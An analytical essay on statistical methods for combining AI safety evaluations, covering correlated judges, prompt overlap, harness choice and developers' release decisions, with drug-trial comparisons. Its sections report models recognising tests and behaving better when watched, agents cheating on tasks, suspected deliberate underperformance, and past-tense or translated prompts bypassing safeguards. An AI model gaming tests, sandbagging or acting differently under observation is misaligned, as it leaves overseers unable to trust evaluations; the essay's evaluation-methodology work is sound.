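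Testing the judge on answers already known to be unsafe takes less work. If it misses 25 out of 100, the 95% interval for its miss rate is 17% to 35%, which is precise enough for a rough correction. The answers must resemble the ones in the evaluation, because a judge that catches blunt instructions for fraud may miss the same instructions inside a story.

### Separate judges

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several as judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge model.

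Researchers often express this as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the formula is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge, whereas Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Some of those items were ambiguous, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between 72% and 94%, and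 established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of it.

The table gives results from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) for 300 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The judges had to choose the better answer in each pair, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Average accuracy | Majority accuracy |
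|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.29 | 2.3 | 65% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 71% | 68% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.41 | 2.0 | 68% | 67% |
| All eleven | 0.25 | 3.1 | 67% | 71% |

Choosing frontier judges from different companies did not make their errors more independent. On a second dataset, RewardBench, the average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, 0.40 between Gemini models, and 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open one. With 300 pairs, differences of a few points in accuracy may be due to chance, but the differences in correlation are large.

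Suppose two judges each miss 25% of unsafe answers, and the evaluator counts an answer as unsafe if either judge labels it so. If their misses were independent, both judges would miss 6% of unsafe answers. They would both miss 17% if the correlation were 0.56, the average for the GPT, Claude and Grok judges on RewardBench, and 8% if it were 0.07. These figures assume that misses on unsafe answers are as correlated as wrong choices between two answers, which nobody has shown. A small judge may also miss more than 25%. Still, a second judge of a very different kind is probably more useful than a second frontier judge, and the evaluator can check whether it helps on the human-labelled sample. Using a separate judge for each evaluation offers less protection, because judges with the same blind spot would lower the measured rates of unsafe answers in all the evaluations together.

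### Copied and clustered prompts

Publicly available safety benchmarks are small and often overlap. According to Beyer and colleagues, the common ones have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often test only 40 to 160 of them without documenting how they chose them. An evaluator who combines two such subsets may therefore use the same prompts twice without noticing.

If two evaluations of equal size share half their prompts, and the model responds to the shared ones in the same way each time, their chance errors have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose this is true of every pair of the three fraud evaluations, whose p-values are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20. Correcting for the correlation raises Stouffer's combined p-value from 0.007 to 0.040, which is above the threshold of 0.017 for three harms, so the evaluator can no longer claim a fault for fraud. Removing duplicates before the test is better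 than correcting for them afterwards, because the evaluator can put the saved effort into new prompts.

Prompts from one template cause a similar problem within a single evaluation. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats each template as a unit. The evaluator subtracts the overall unsafe rate from each answer's score of 0 or 1, adds up the differences within each template, squares these totals and adds the squares:

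standard error = √(sum of squared template totals) / number of prompts

Suppose 200 prompts come from 20 templates of ten, and the model gives six unsafe answers. The ordinary standard error is 1.2 percentage points. If the six answers come from six different templates, the clustered standard error is 1.0 points. If they all come from one template, it is 2.9 points, and the p-value rises from 0.016 to roughly 0.25. The approximation is crude with only 20 templates, but it accounts for the possibility that the model has a single weakness that the evaluator happened to test ten times. The evaluator should still read those six answers, since a weakness to one kind of request can matter a lot.

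Hossain and colleagues measured how much clustering affects significance tests when ten judges vote on the same items. They drew thousands of samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the judges preferred one group of answers. For one type of question, the result was significant in 79% of samples when they counted each vote as a separate observation, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once. For mathematics questions the two methods almost always agreed, so an evaluator cannot assume that the same correction fits every type of question.

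Clustering across evaluations works in the same way. The evaluator groups all versions of one request together, whichever evaluations they appear in, and has to identify them by content. In the *Latent Safety Probes* data, different rows could contain the same underlying request, so Li and colleagues ran a second study that kept all versions of a request in either the training data or the test data.

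Standard errors don't account for kinds of request that every benchmark leaves out. Beyer and colleagues note that most harmful prompts in common benchmarks are short, blunt, single-turn and in English. They also note that rewording a request in the past tense or translating it has bypassed models' safeguards. Developers may also train a model on public prompts or similar ones, which makes it look safer on every benchmark that uses them.

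### One harness, system prompt or checkpoint

The harness is the software that sends prompts to the model, adds a system prompt and collects the answers. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same 100 HarmBench prompts in six setups that a careful researcher might use. The attack succeeded on 77% of prompts in their reference setup, 85% with a different chat template and other default settings, 71% with the model's weights stored at lower precision, and 47% without a system prompt.

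If an evaluator runs a whole battery in one of these setups, the choice of setup affects every result. The rates in the five setups with a system prompt have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, although some of this may be chance. The chance error of one 100-prompt benchmark at these rates is about 4 points, and averaging five benchmarks reduces it to about 2. Adding benchmarks does not reduce the error of about 5 points from the setup.

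Evaluators should test the exact version that users will get, with its system prompt, settings and final weights. Otherwise, a large battery of tests gives a precise estimate for a different version. For example, many researchers have the model choose its most probable next word at every step, whereas chatbots usually choose with some randomness. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that a model can look safe under the first method and still produce harmful answers a significant share of the time under the second. If the system will run in several setups, evaluators can run the battery in each and report the range of results.

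### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Developers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning.

Newer figures are higher but measure something different. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from an investigator that examines the model's internal activity and a judge model that scores the findings, so they too depend on a judge. The post mainly criticises Anthropic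 for not reporting whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested would miss many cases in which it recognises a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open models almost never mentioned being tested, and instead studied awareness through their internal activity. This awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and it disappeared even in capable models when the system prompt no longer told them to reflect on their own thinking. A harness that adds such instructions to every evaluation could therefore make the model aware of being tested in all of them. In 32,000 runs on six models, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* likewise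 found that the framing of the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than remarks in the model's reasoning did.

Awareness of being tested can change behaviour in either direction. Hobbhahn reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour, so tests would make those models look too safe. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, that added one line to a task that tempts a model to cheat. The line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, whereas Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. Across a whole benchmark of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, but it still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task.

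*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), found the opposite bias. It compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks, and all six did worse in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing improved its results, and telling it a wrong objective made them worse. Some of the gap between evaluations and real use may come from differences in the tasks themselves, but the experiment with stated objectives does not have this problem.

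*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that refusals also depended on what the model thought the test was for. Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as tests of its limits. One battery could therefore contain evaluations with opposite biases. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* also describes models that comply more readily with harmful prompts when there seem to be no real consequences.

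Test awareness makes faulty models hardest to detect when a model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. Suppose an evaluator applies the one-fail flag to many faulty models. Each model has a true unsafe rate of 3% on every evaluation, and each evaluation has 200 prompts. The table compares two ways recognition might work.

| Recognition | Faulty models caught with 5 evaluations | With 20 evaluations |
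|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Every model recognises a random 40% of prompts and answers those safely | 57% | 96% |
| 40% of models recognise every prompt and answer safely | 59% | 60% |

Test recognition may vary at random between prompts, or it may be a property of the model. With five evaluations, the two kinds harm the combined test almost equally. Adding 15 more evaluations almost solves the problem if recognition varies between prompts, but hardly helps if it is a property of the model. A recognition rate averaged over transcripts from several models cannot distinguish the two.

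The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends making tests more like real use, keeping information about evaluations out of training data and suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Hobbhahn's results suggest that suppression can expose hidden faults, but it also changes the model under test. Comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use avoids this problem, and Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two. This comparison is the most useful of these measures for an evaluator because it gives both the direction and the size of the bias. It works only after the model is in use somewhere, and only for situations that are common enough in real use to measure.

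### Outside teams

An outside team can bring its own prompts, judges and harness, and has less reason to overlook a fault. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was starting to get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The update says that evaluators need to understand how evaluations go wrong and should hold no equity in the company they assess.

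Some evidence suggests that outside reviewers notice shared weaknesses. According to the review *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR named evaluation awareness as its main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and gave "Uncertain" as its level of agreement with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals. But none of these sources measures whether adding an outside team reduces the number of faults that every evaluation misses. A financially independent team can still share errors with other evaluators if it uses the same judge model or public prompts. A model may also recognise the outside team's tests. When Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model named both Apollo and METR in its reasoning.

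## How developers and evaluators decide from a battery of results

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long reports on their tests of new models and their conclusions. People reach these conclusions by weighing mixed evidence, although some of OpenAI's conclusions read like a count of failed tests. Most of the decisions concern dangerous capabilities, not rates of unsafe answers, so the null hypothesis is that the model's ability is no higher than some threshold, and a score above the threshold counts as a failed test. The flag is a classification that requires the developer to add safeguards or stop development.

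### Biology tests at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability for each kind of severe harm it tracks. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk, and the model needs safeguards before release. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat, and the model needs safeguards even during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human help.

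No benchmark directly measures how much a model would help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI instead tests troubleshooting of laboratory work, a skill it believes novices lack, and compares the model with human experts. The table shows the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Three of the thresholds are estimates of how an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and the threshold for tacit knowledge is the experts' consensus score.

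| Evaluation | Questions | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct, as it did in earlier system cards, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. With this scoring, three of the four scores are above their thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI decided to treat the model as High. It said laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion.

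A one-fail rule and a majority rule would both have flagged the model on these results, so the decision does not show which rule is closer to OpenAI's. The two rules would have given different outcomes if OpenAI had counted the results differently. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because models may now score too high for these tests to distinguish between them.

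| What counts | Scores above threshold | One-fail | Majority | All-fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tests, refusals correct | 3 of 4 | High | High | not High |
| All four tests, refusals wrong | 2 of 4 | High | not High | not High |
| Without the two tests OpenAI may retire, refusals correct | 1 of 2 | High | not High | not High |

Under a majority rule, the classification would depend on how OpenAI scores refusals and which tests it has retired. Only the rule that flags a model when any one test fails agrees with OpenAI's High classification in every row. All four tests concern laboratory troubleshooting, so they come closer to the common-test assumption than most batteries do, and a rule that pools them would be defensible here.

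OpenAI compares the scores with the thresholds and gives no p-value or error rate for the decision. We can estimate the p-values by treating the questions as independent and the thresholds as exact. If refusals count as correct, the p-values are far below 0.001 for virology and TroubleshootingBench, 0.031 for tacit knowledge and about 0.97 for ProtocolQA. To test whether at least three abilities are above their thresholds, the partial conjunction test discards the two smallest p-values and doubles the smaller of the other two. The result is 0.062, which slightly misses the 5% level even with every refusal counted as correct. The evidence that at least two are above their thresholds is strong even if refusals count as wrong, with an overall p-value of about 0.003.

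The thresholds are uncertain too. The 36.4% threshold for TroubleshootingBench comes from 12 experts' scores. If they were a random sample of experts, there would be a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all 12 scored below the true 80th percentile. A p-value that treats the threshold as exact doesn't account for this uncertainty.

OpenAI used four other evaluations to decide whether the model was Critical. They test whether it can predict the results of unpublished or specialised experiments on proteins and viruses.

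| Evaluation | Threshold | Best result reported for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging of modified virus shells | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus and its bacterial host (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

None of the results crossed its threshold, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. This reasoning has the form of a pass-all gate, which releases a model when no test fails. OpenAI does not say whether one result above its threshold would have been enough for a Critical rating.

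Chance error hardly matters for these four results. The first is a rank correlation over 1,100 sequences, and if those were independent, a score of 0.528 would be more than three standard errors below the threshold of 0.600. The thresholds themselves are a larger source of uncertainty, which a p-value would not measure. OpenAI calls them preliminary, and it set most of them with the help of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If the right threshold for the first test were 0.50, the model would be above it.

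OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates evaluations "used to assess" each biological level from "additional informational assessments" more clearly than the previous model's documentation did. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes some of the more exploratory work, including an exercise in which the model had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work. OpenAI had no threshold yet for a worrying result. In another exercise, two experts in pandemic science tried to get new threat ideas from a version of the model without safeguards, and reported that it struggled to combine known concepts into novel scenarios. Expert judgments like this can inform a decision, but they can't be entered into a formula for combining p-values.

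The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the model scored slightly lower than the previous one on the High-level biology tests. OpenAI kept the High classification. Mowshowitz worries that the model may have underperformed on purpose, in which case the lower scores would not be reassuring.

### Cybersecurity and self-improvement

OpenAI's definition of a Critical cybersecurity capability is a one-fail rule, since meeting either of two conditions is enough. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

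For GPT-6 Astra, the evidence on these conditions was mixed. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw it had memorised. The model succeeded against ten of 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's own systems, compared with one for its predecessor.

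OpenAI's experts also had the model look for attacks on a browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours it had one for the official release. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. The outside company Irregular found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for its predecessor. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

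OpenAI classified the model as Critical despite the negative results, whereas an all-fail rule would have cleared it. OpenAI's approach looks right because experts can run an attack to confirm that it works, which they cannot do with a high score. The chance of a false alarm about that attack is therefore close to zero. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, since it might have succeeded with more time or a better set-up. OpenAI likewise calls its evaluations a lower bound on what the model can do. The definition still requires judgement, because it refers to "many" systems and the number of successful attacks does not determine how many is enough.

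OpenAI also made the decision in two stages. According to *Path to Astra*, the company first announced that the model might reach the Critical level, then ran more evaluations before deciding that it did. It had already tightened its internal safeguards after the first assessment. A two-stage procedure reduces the harm from false alarms under a strict first rule, since they lead to more testing and temporary precautions instead of a final verdict.

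OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. In one of the tests, the model had to find 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. It scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, with a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 88%. With so few tasks, a score a little below a threshold is weak evidence that the model's ability is below it. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the High level, but GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not.

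Single evaluations also have counting rules built in. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, the model succeeds only if it resists all n attacks, so one failure is enough to flag it. A model that resists each attack 99% of the time would resist 20 independent attacks 82% of the time. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes control of the program. SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, counts a challenge as solved only if the model meets all six objectives. The same behaviour can therefore score high or low depending on the rule, and an evaluator who combines these scores is mixing results from different rules.

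### Anthropic's risk ratings and METR's reviews

Anthropic states its conclusions as verbal ratings. Its August 2026 Risk Report covers February to July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low", and the rating for automated research and development stayed at "low", but with less confidence than before.

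Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress compared with the rate before AI assistance. No single benchmark measures the speed of a company's research, so someone has to estimate it from task scores and other evidence instead of counting failed tests. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* reports that Anthropic found faster-than-linear growth in its models' capabilities but judged that the threshold had not been reached.

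Anthropic's best task-based evaluations for this risk have also saturated. A saturated test gives nearly the same score to a model just below the threshold and to one well above it, so its likelihood ratio in the earlier calculation is close to 1, and so is the product of several such ratios. Saturated tests would flag every new model whether the rule required one failure or all of them, so no choice of r would help. Anthropic has to rely on other evidence until it has harder tests.

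A developer can change a model's risk rating for reasons outside the test battery. Anthropic uses classifiers (separate models that screen conversations) to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its earlier risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, although the models and their test scores had not changed. A formula that used only evaluation results would not have reflected this change.

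Ratings like these are hard for outsiders to check, and Anthropic has asked METR to review some of them. METR (2026) examined the automated research part of the February 2026 Risk Report and published both an original and an updated review. The updated review anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The argument in a risk report can therefore change after criticism, which is a strength if the criticism is good, but it also means that the final text is not a record of Anthropic's original reasoning.

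METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the evidence behind its conclusions. METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tries to mark where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions, so readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust, but not how much weight each piece of evidence received.

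METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that some parts would have benefited from more analysis. Such reviews test whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. They cannot supply a false-alarm rate or a miss rate, because those rates describe how a fixed rule performs over many decisions, and a rating reached by argument does not follow a fixed rule.

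### Public scorecards

Publishers of scorecards have to compare dozens of models at once, so they are more likely to use a formula. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five evaluations into one score. It averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. The index leaves out subjects such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and so avoids some of the disagreement between benchmarks found in the correlation studies.

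An average lets good results make up for a bad one. Suppose an index scores two invented models by averaging each model's safe-answer rates on five harms.

| Model | Weapons | Fraud | Self-harm | Child safety | Cyberattacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 91.2% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

Model A ranks higher even though it gives unsafe answers to 40% of the requests about weapons. If the evaluator required a safe-answer rate of at least 85% on each harm, A would fail and B would pass. Averaging over more harms makes the problem worse, because answering every weapons request lowers an average of five harms by at most 20 points, but an average of 20 harms by at most 5.

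Combining refusals with helpfulness in one score has a similar effect. If refusals count twice as much as answers to harmless requests, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 98% of harmless ones scores 92.7. One that refuses 96% and answers 80% scores 90.7, although it complies with fewer than half as many harmful requests. A customer choosing a model for everyday work may reasonably prefer the first, and Artificial Analysis designed the index to help people choose. The index would be a poor substitute for a limit on harmful answers when a developer decides whether to release a model.

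Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security, reports each hazard separately in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model releases. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The table shows three of the tracker's results for models from November 2026. The first two are the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, and the third is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task.

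| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The average of the three rates for Gemini 4 Neon is 6.6%. An evaluator with a limit of 7% would pass the model on the average but fail it on its cheating rate. The average also has no clear meaning, because it mixes attempts by a hostile user with ordinary work. Gray Swan's table gives separate results without a flag, which avoids both problems but leaves the reader to decide what rate is tolerable for each hazard.

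An average can also hide a bad result within a single benchmark. The cheating rate is a mean over 25 scenarios, so 8.0% could mean that the model cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. The second pattern would be a specific fault, which a developer might be able to repair, rather than a general tendency. An evaluator needs the results for each scenario to tell which pattern occurred.

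### Fisher's method on one language model

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to the statistical theory, although it does not concern safety. Developers who build products on someone else's language model often cannot tell when the provider has changed it. The study tried to detect such changes from the text a model writes, using five OpenAI models and Meta's Llama 3 70B.

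Each OpenAI model wrote 2,000 invented reviews, 1,200 news stories and 1,200 news-related tweets. The researchers measured features of each text, such as its emotional tone, how analytical it sounds and how varied its vocabulary is. For each feature, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distributions in two collections of text. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so it can detect a change in the average, spread or shape. The null hypothesis is that the same model wrote both collections.

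This produces one p-value per feature. Dima and colleagues describe two ways to reach an overall decision: Bonferroni's rule, which flags the model if any p-value falls below a corrected threshold, and Fisher's method.

Dima and colleagues correctly state that Fisher's method needs independent p-values, and they write of carefully selecting a few independent features. But all the features come from the same texts, so if one collection happens by chance to contain more cheerful reviews, every measure related to cheerfulness will shift. Four of the features they describe come from the same word-counting program, and two others, MTLD and Maas, both measure variety of vocabulary. Although one of these two rises with variety and the other falls, they are still not independent, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects shifts in either direction.

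Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent, so related features can make it report changes too often. Suppose it combines seven features at the 5% level: the four from the word-counting program, one measure of sentiment and the two measures of vocabulary. If the two vocabulary measures always gave the same p-value and all the others were independent, the method would report a change in an unchanged model about 7% of the time. If all seven always gave the same p-value, the rate would be 18%. The true rate is probably between 5% and 18%, depending on which features are combined.

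An evaluator can avoid the problem with the study's existing data. They can pool the two collections, split the texts at random into two new ones and recalculate Fisher's sum, then repeat this a few thousand times. If the texts are independent draws, the share of shuffles with a sum at least as large as the original is a valid p-value. This holds however strongly the features depend on each other, because each text keeps all its features when it moves. Shuffling within each type of review or story also keeps the mix of subjects the same.

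The paper also describes the test's result as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which is the common misreading of a p-value. A small overall p-value would show only that the model has changed, perhaps in a harmless way. Still, an evaluator who has run a safety battery on one version of a model could use the method to check with little effort whether the version behind the public service writes the same way, and rerun the battery if it does not.

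### Expert judgement or a fixed formula

The best argument for expert judgement is that tests go wrong in ways their scores do not reveal. OpenAI is retiring a biology test in which the model had to pick working proteins out of groups of five. The testers did not tell the model that each group contained exactly one working protein, but transcripts showed that some early versions had worked this out from a label in the test environment containing "single_true". GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on this test. A formula would have given that zero the same weight as a result from a sound test, but a person who had read the transcripts would have discounted it.

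Developers and evaluators can also use judgement to weigh evidence that has no p-value, such as a working attack on a browser, and facts about safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifier gap. They can allow for doubts about whether a test measures the right thing. For example, OpenAI's laboratory questions are a proxy for the help a novice would get, and correcting for multiple testing doesn't make them a better proxy.

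The main objection to an unstated rule is that a developer can adjust it after seeing the results. Suppose a model takes five evaluations of 200 prompts each, and its unsafe rate is three times the tolerated rate on one and exactly the tolerated rate on the other four. A rule that flags the model if any test fails catches it 59% of the time. If the developer can dismiss one failure as a defect in the test, the model is flagged only when at least two tests fail, and the chance of catching it drops to about 4%. For a model with three times the tolerated rate on all five evaluations, the chance drops only from 98% to 88%. Excusing one failure therefore mostly protects models with an isolated fault, which are the ones the one-fail rule is meant to catch.

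This can happen even when the developer is honest. Most evaluations have some real weakness, and people look harder for one when the result is unwelcome. If a developer checks for defects only in the tests its model failed, it will find defects only in those tests.

OpenAI replaced two of its Critical-level biology tests in the same system card that reports the results. A developer could use such a change to drop unwelcome evidence, and publishing both the old and new results is a simple way to address that suspicion. OpenAI did so, publishing the old results one last time, and says that it had begun work on the replacement before it tested GPT-6 Astra. The model was below the threshold on both retired tests, so the old and new sets lead to the same decision.

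The change to the framework is harder to assess. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework after GPT-6 Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which implied that the company would write those standards at some point. The definition of Critical in September's system card is almost word for word the one from 2025, so OpenAI did not change the threshold to keep the model below it.

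The new requirements are also a real burden, since Constantin estimates that the added monitoring takes about 20% of computing power. Still, a company that writes a safety standard while a finished model is waiting for release has a strong reason to write one the model can meet. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a standard written before the model existed.

Another advantage of a fixed formula is that evaluators can calculate its error rates. To do the same for expert judgement, they would need a long record of decisions that later turned out right or wrong. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical, so hardly any record exists yet for the most serious decisions.

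A developer can combine the two approaches by fixing a formula before testing begins and then letting experts flag the model on other grounds, but not clear a model that the formula has flagged. The formula specifies which evaluations count, their thresholds and how many failures flag the model. The combined procedure catches every fault that the formula alone would have caught, so its miss rate is no higher than the formula's. It also produces more false alarms, because the experts add their own to the formula's. A developer that finds this too strict could allow experts to set aside a failing test, but only after an outside reviewer agrees that the test is defective and would have been judged defective if the model had passed it.

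## How drug approval and toxicology decide from several tests

Drug regulators and toxicologists have long used fixed rules for combining tests, and they can check some of the results against evidence from other sources. One rule requires all the tests to be positive, another requires only one, and a third requires most. A positive result in a drug trial means that the drug works, while in a toxicity test it means that the chemical may be harmful.

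### Two successful trials for a new drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally required at least two well-controlled trials, each convincing on its own, to show that a new drug works. In practice, each trial had to reject the null hypothesis of no benefit with a one-sided p-value of 0.025 or less. A drug with no benefit passes one such trial 2.5% of the time and two independent trials 0.0625% of the time (0.025²). *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) gives these rates as 250 and 6 false positives in 10,000.

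Pawel, Roos and Held (2025) point out in *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* that this is the maximum rule for two tests. The overall p-value is the square of the larger p-value, and approval requires it to be at most 0.000625. The chance of a wrong approval is this low if the drug is useless in both trials. If the drug works for the patients in one trial but not for those in the other, the chance can approach 2.5%, the limit for an intersection-union test.

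The two-trials rule puts the burden of proof on the drug company, so its closest equivalent for AI models is the gate that requires evidence of safety from every evaluation, rather than the flag raised only when every test fails.

The two-trial rule rejects more drugs that work. If each trial has 90% power, an effective drug passes both 81% of the time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many candidates are useless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates work. After one trial each, regulators would approve 90 effective drugs and about 22 useless ones, so a fifth of the approved drugs would be useless. After two, they would approve 81 effective drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless one. If half of the candidates worked, less than 3% of the drugs approved after one trial would be useless, and a second trial would add much less.

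Pawel and colleagues use the RESPIRE trials to show how the rule can conflict with other methods. These two trials tested the antibiotic ciprofloxacin against the lung disease bronchiectasis and gave one-sided p-values of 0.004 and 0.144. The second trial failed, so the drug did not meet the rule. But when the researchers pooled the two estimates in a meta-analysis, which amounts to Stouffer's rule with weights, the 95% interval excluded the possibility of no effect.

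The table applies six rules to these results. The right-hand column gives the largest p-value the second trial could have with the drug still being approved, assuming that the first trial had a p-value of 0.0001 and that every rule is set to the same false-approval rate of 0.0625%.

| Rule | Overall p-value for RESPIRE | Largest p-value allowed in the second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials (maximum) | 0.021 | 0.025 |
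| Edgington (sum of the p-values) | 0.011 | 0.035 |
| Pearson (Fisher's formula applied to 1 − p) | 0.011 | 0.035 |
| Meta-analysis (Stouffer, equal weights in the last column) | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Fisher | 0.005 | 0.58 |
| Tippett (minimum) | 0.008 | any |

All six overall p-values for RESPIRE are between 0.000625 and 0.025. The two-trials rule and the meta-analysis therefore conflict because they use different false-approval rates, and they agree when both use the same one. The rules differ more in how they treat a weak result in the second trial. Under Fisher's rule, the drug would be approved even if the second trial's result were slightly unfavorable. Edgington's rule is almost as strict as the two-trials rule, but it allows a trial to narrowly miss significance.

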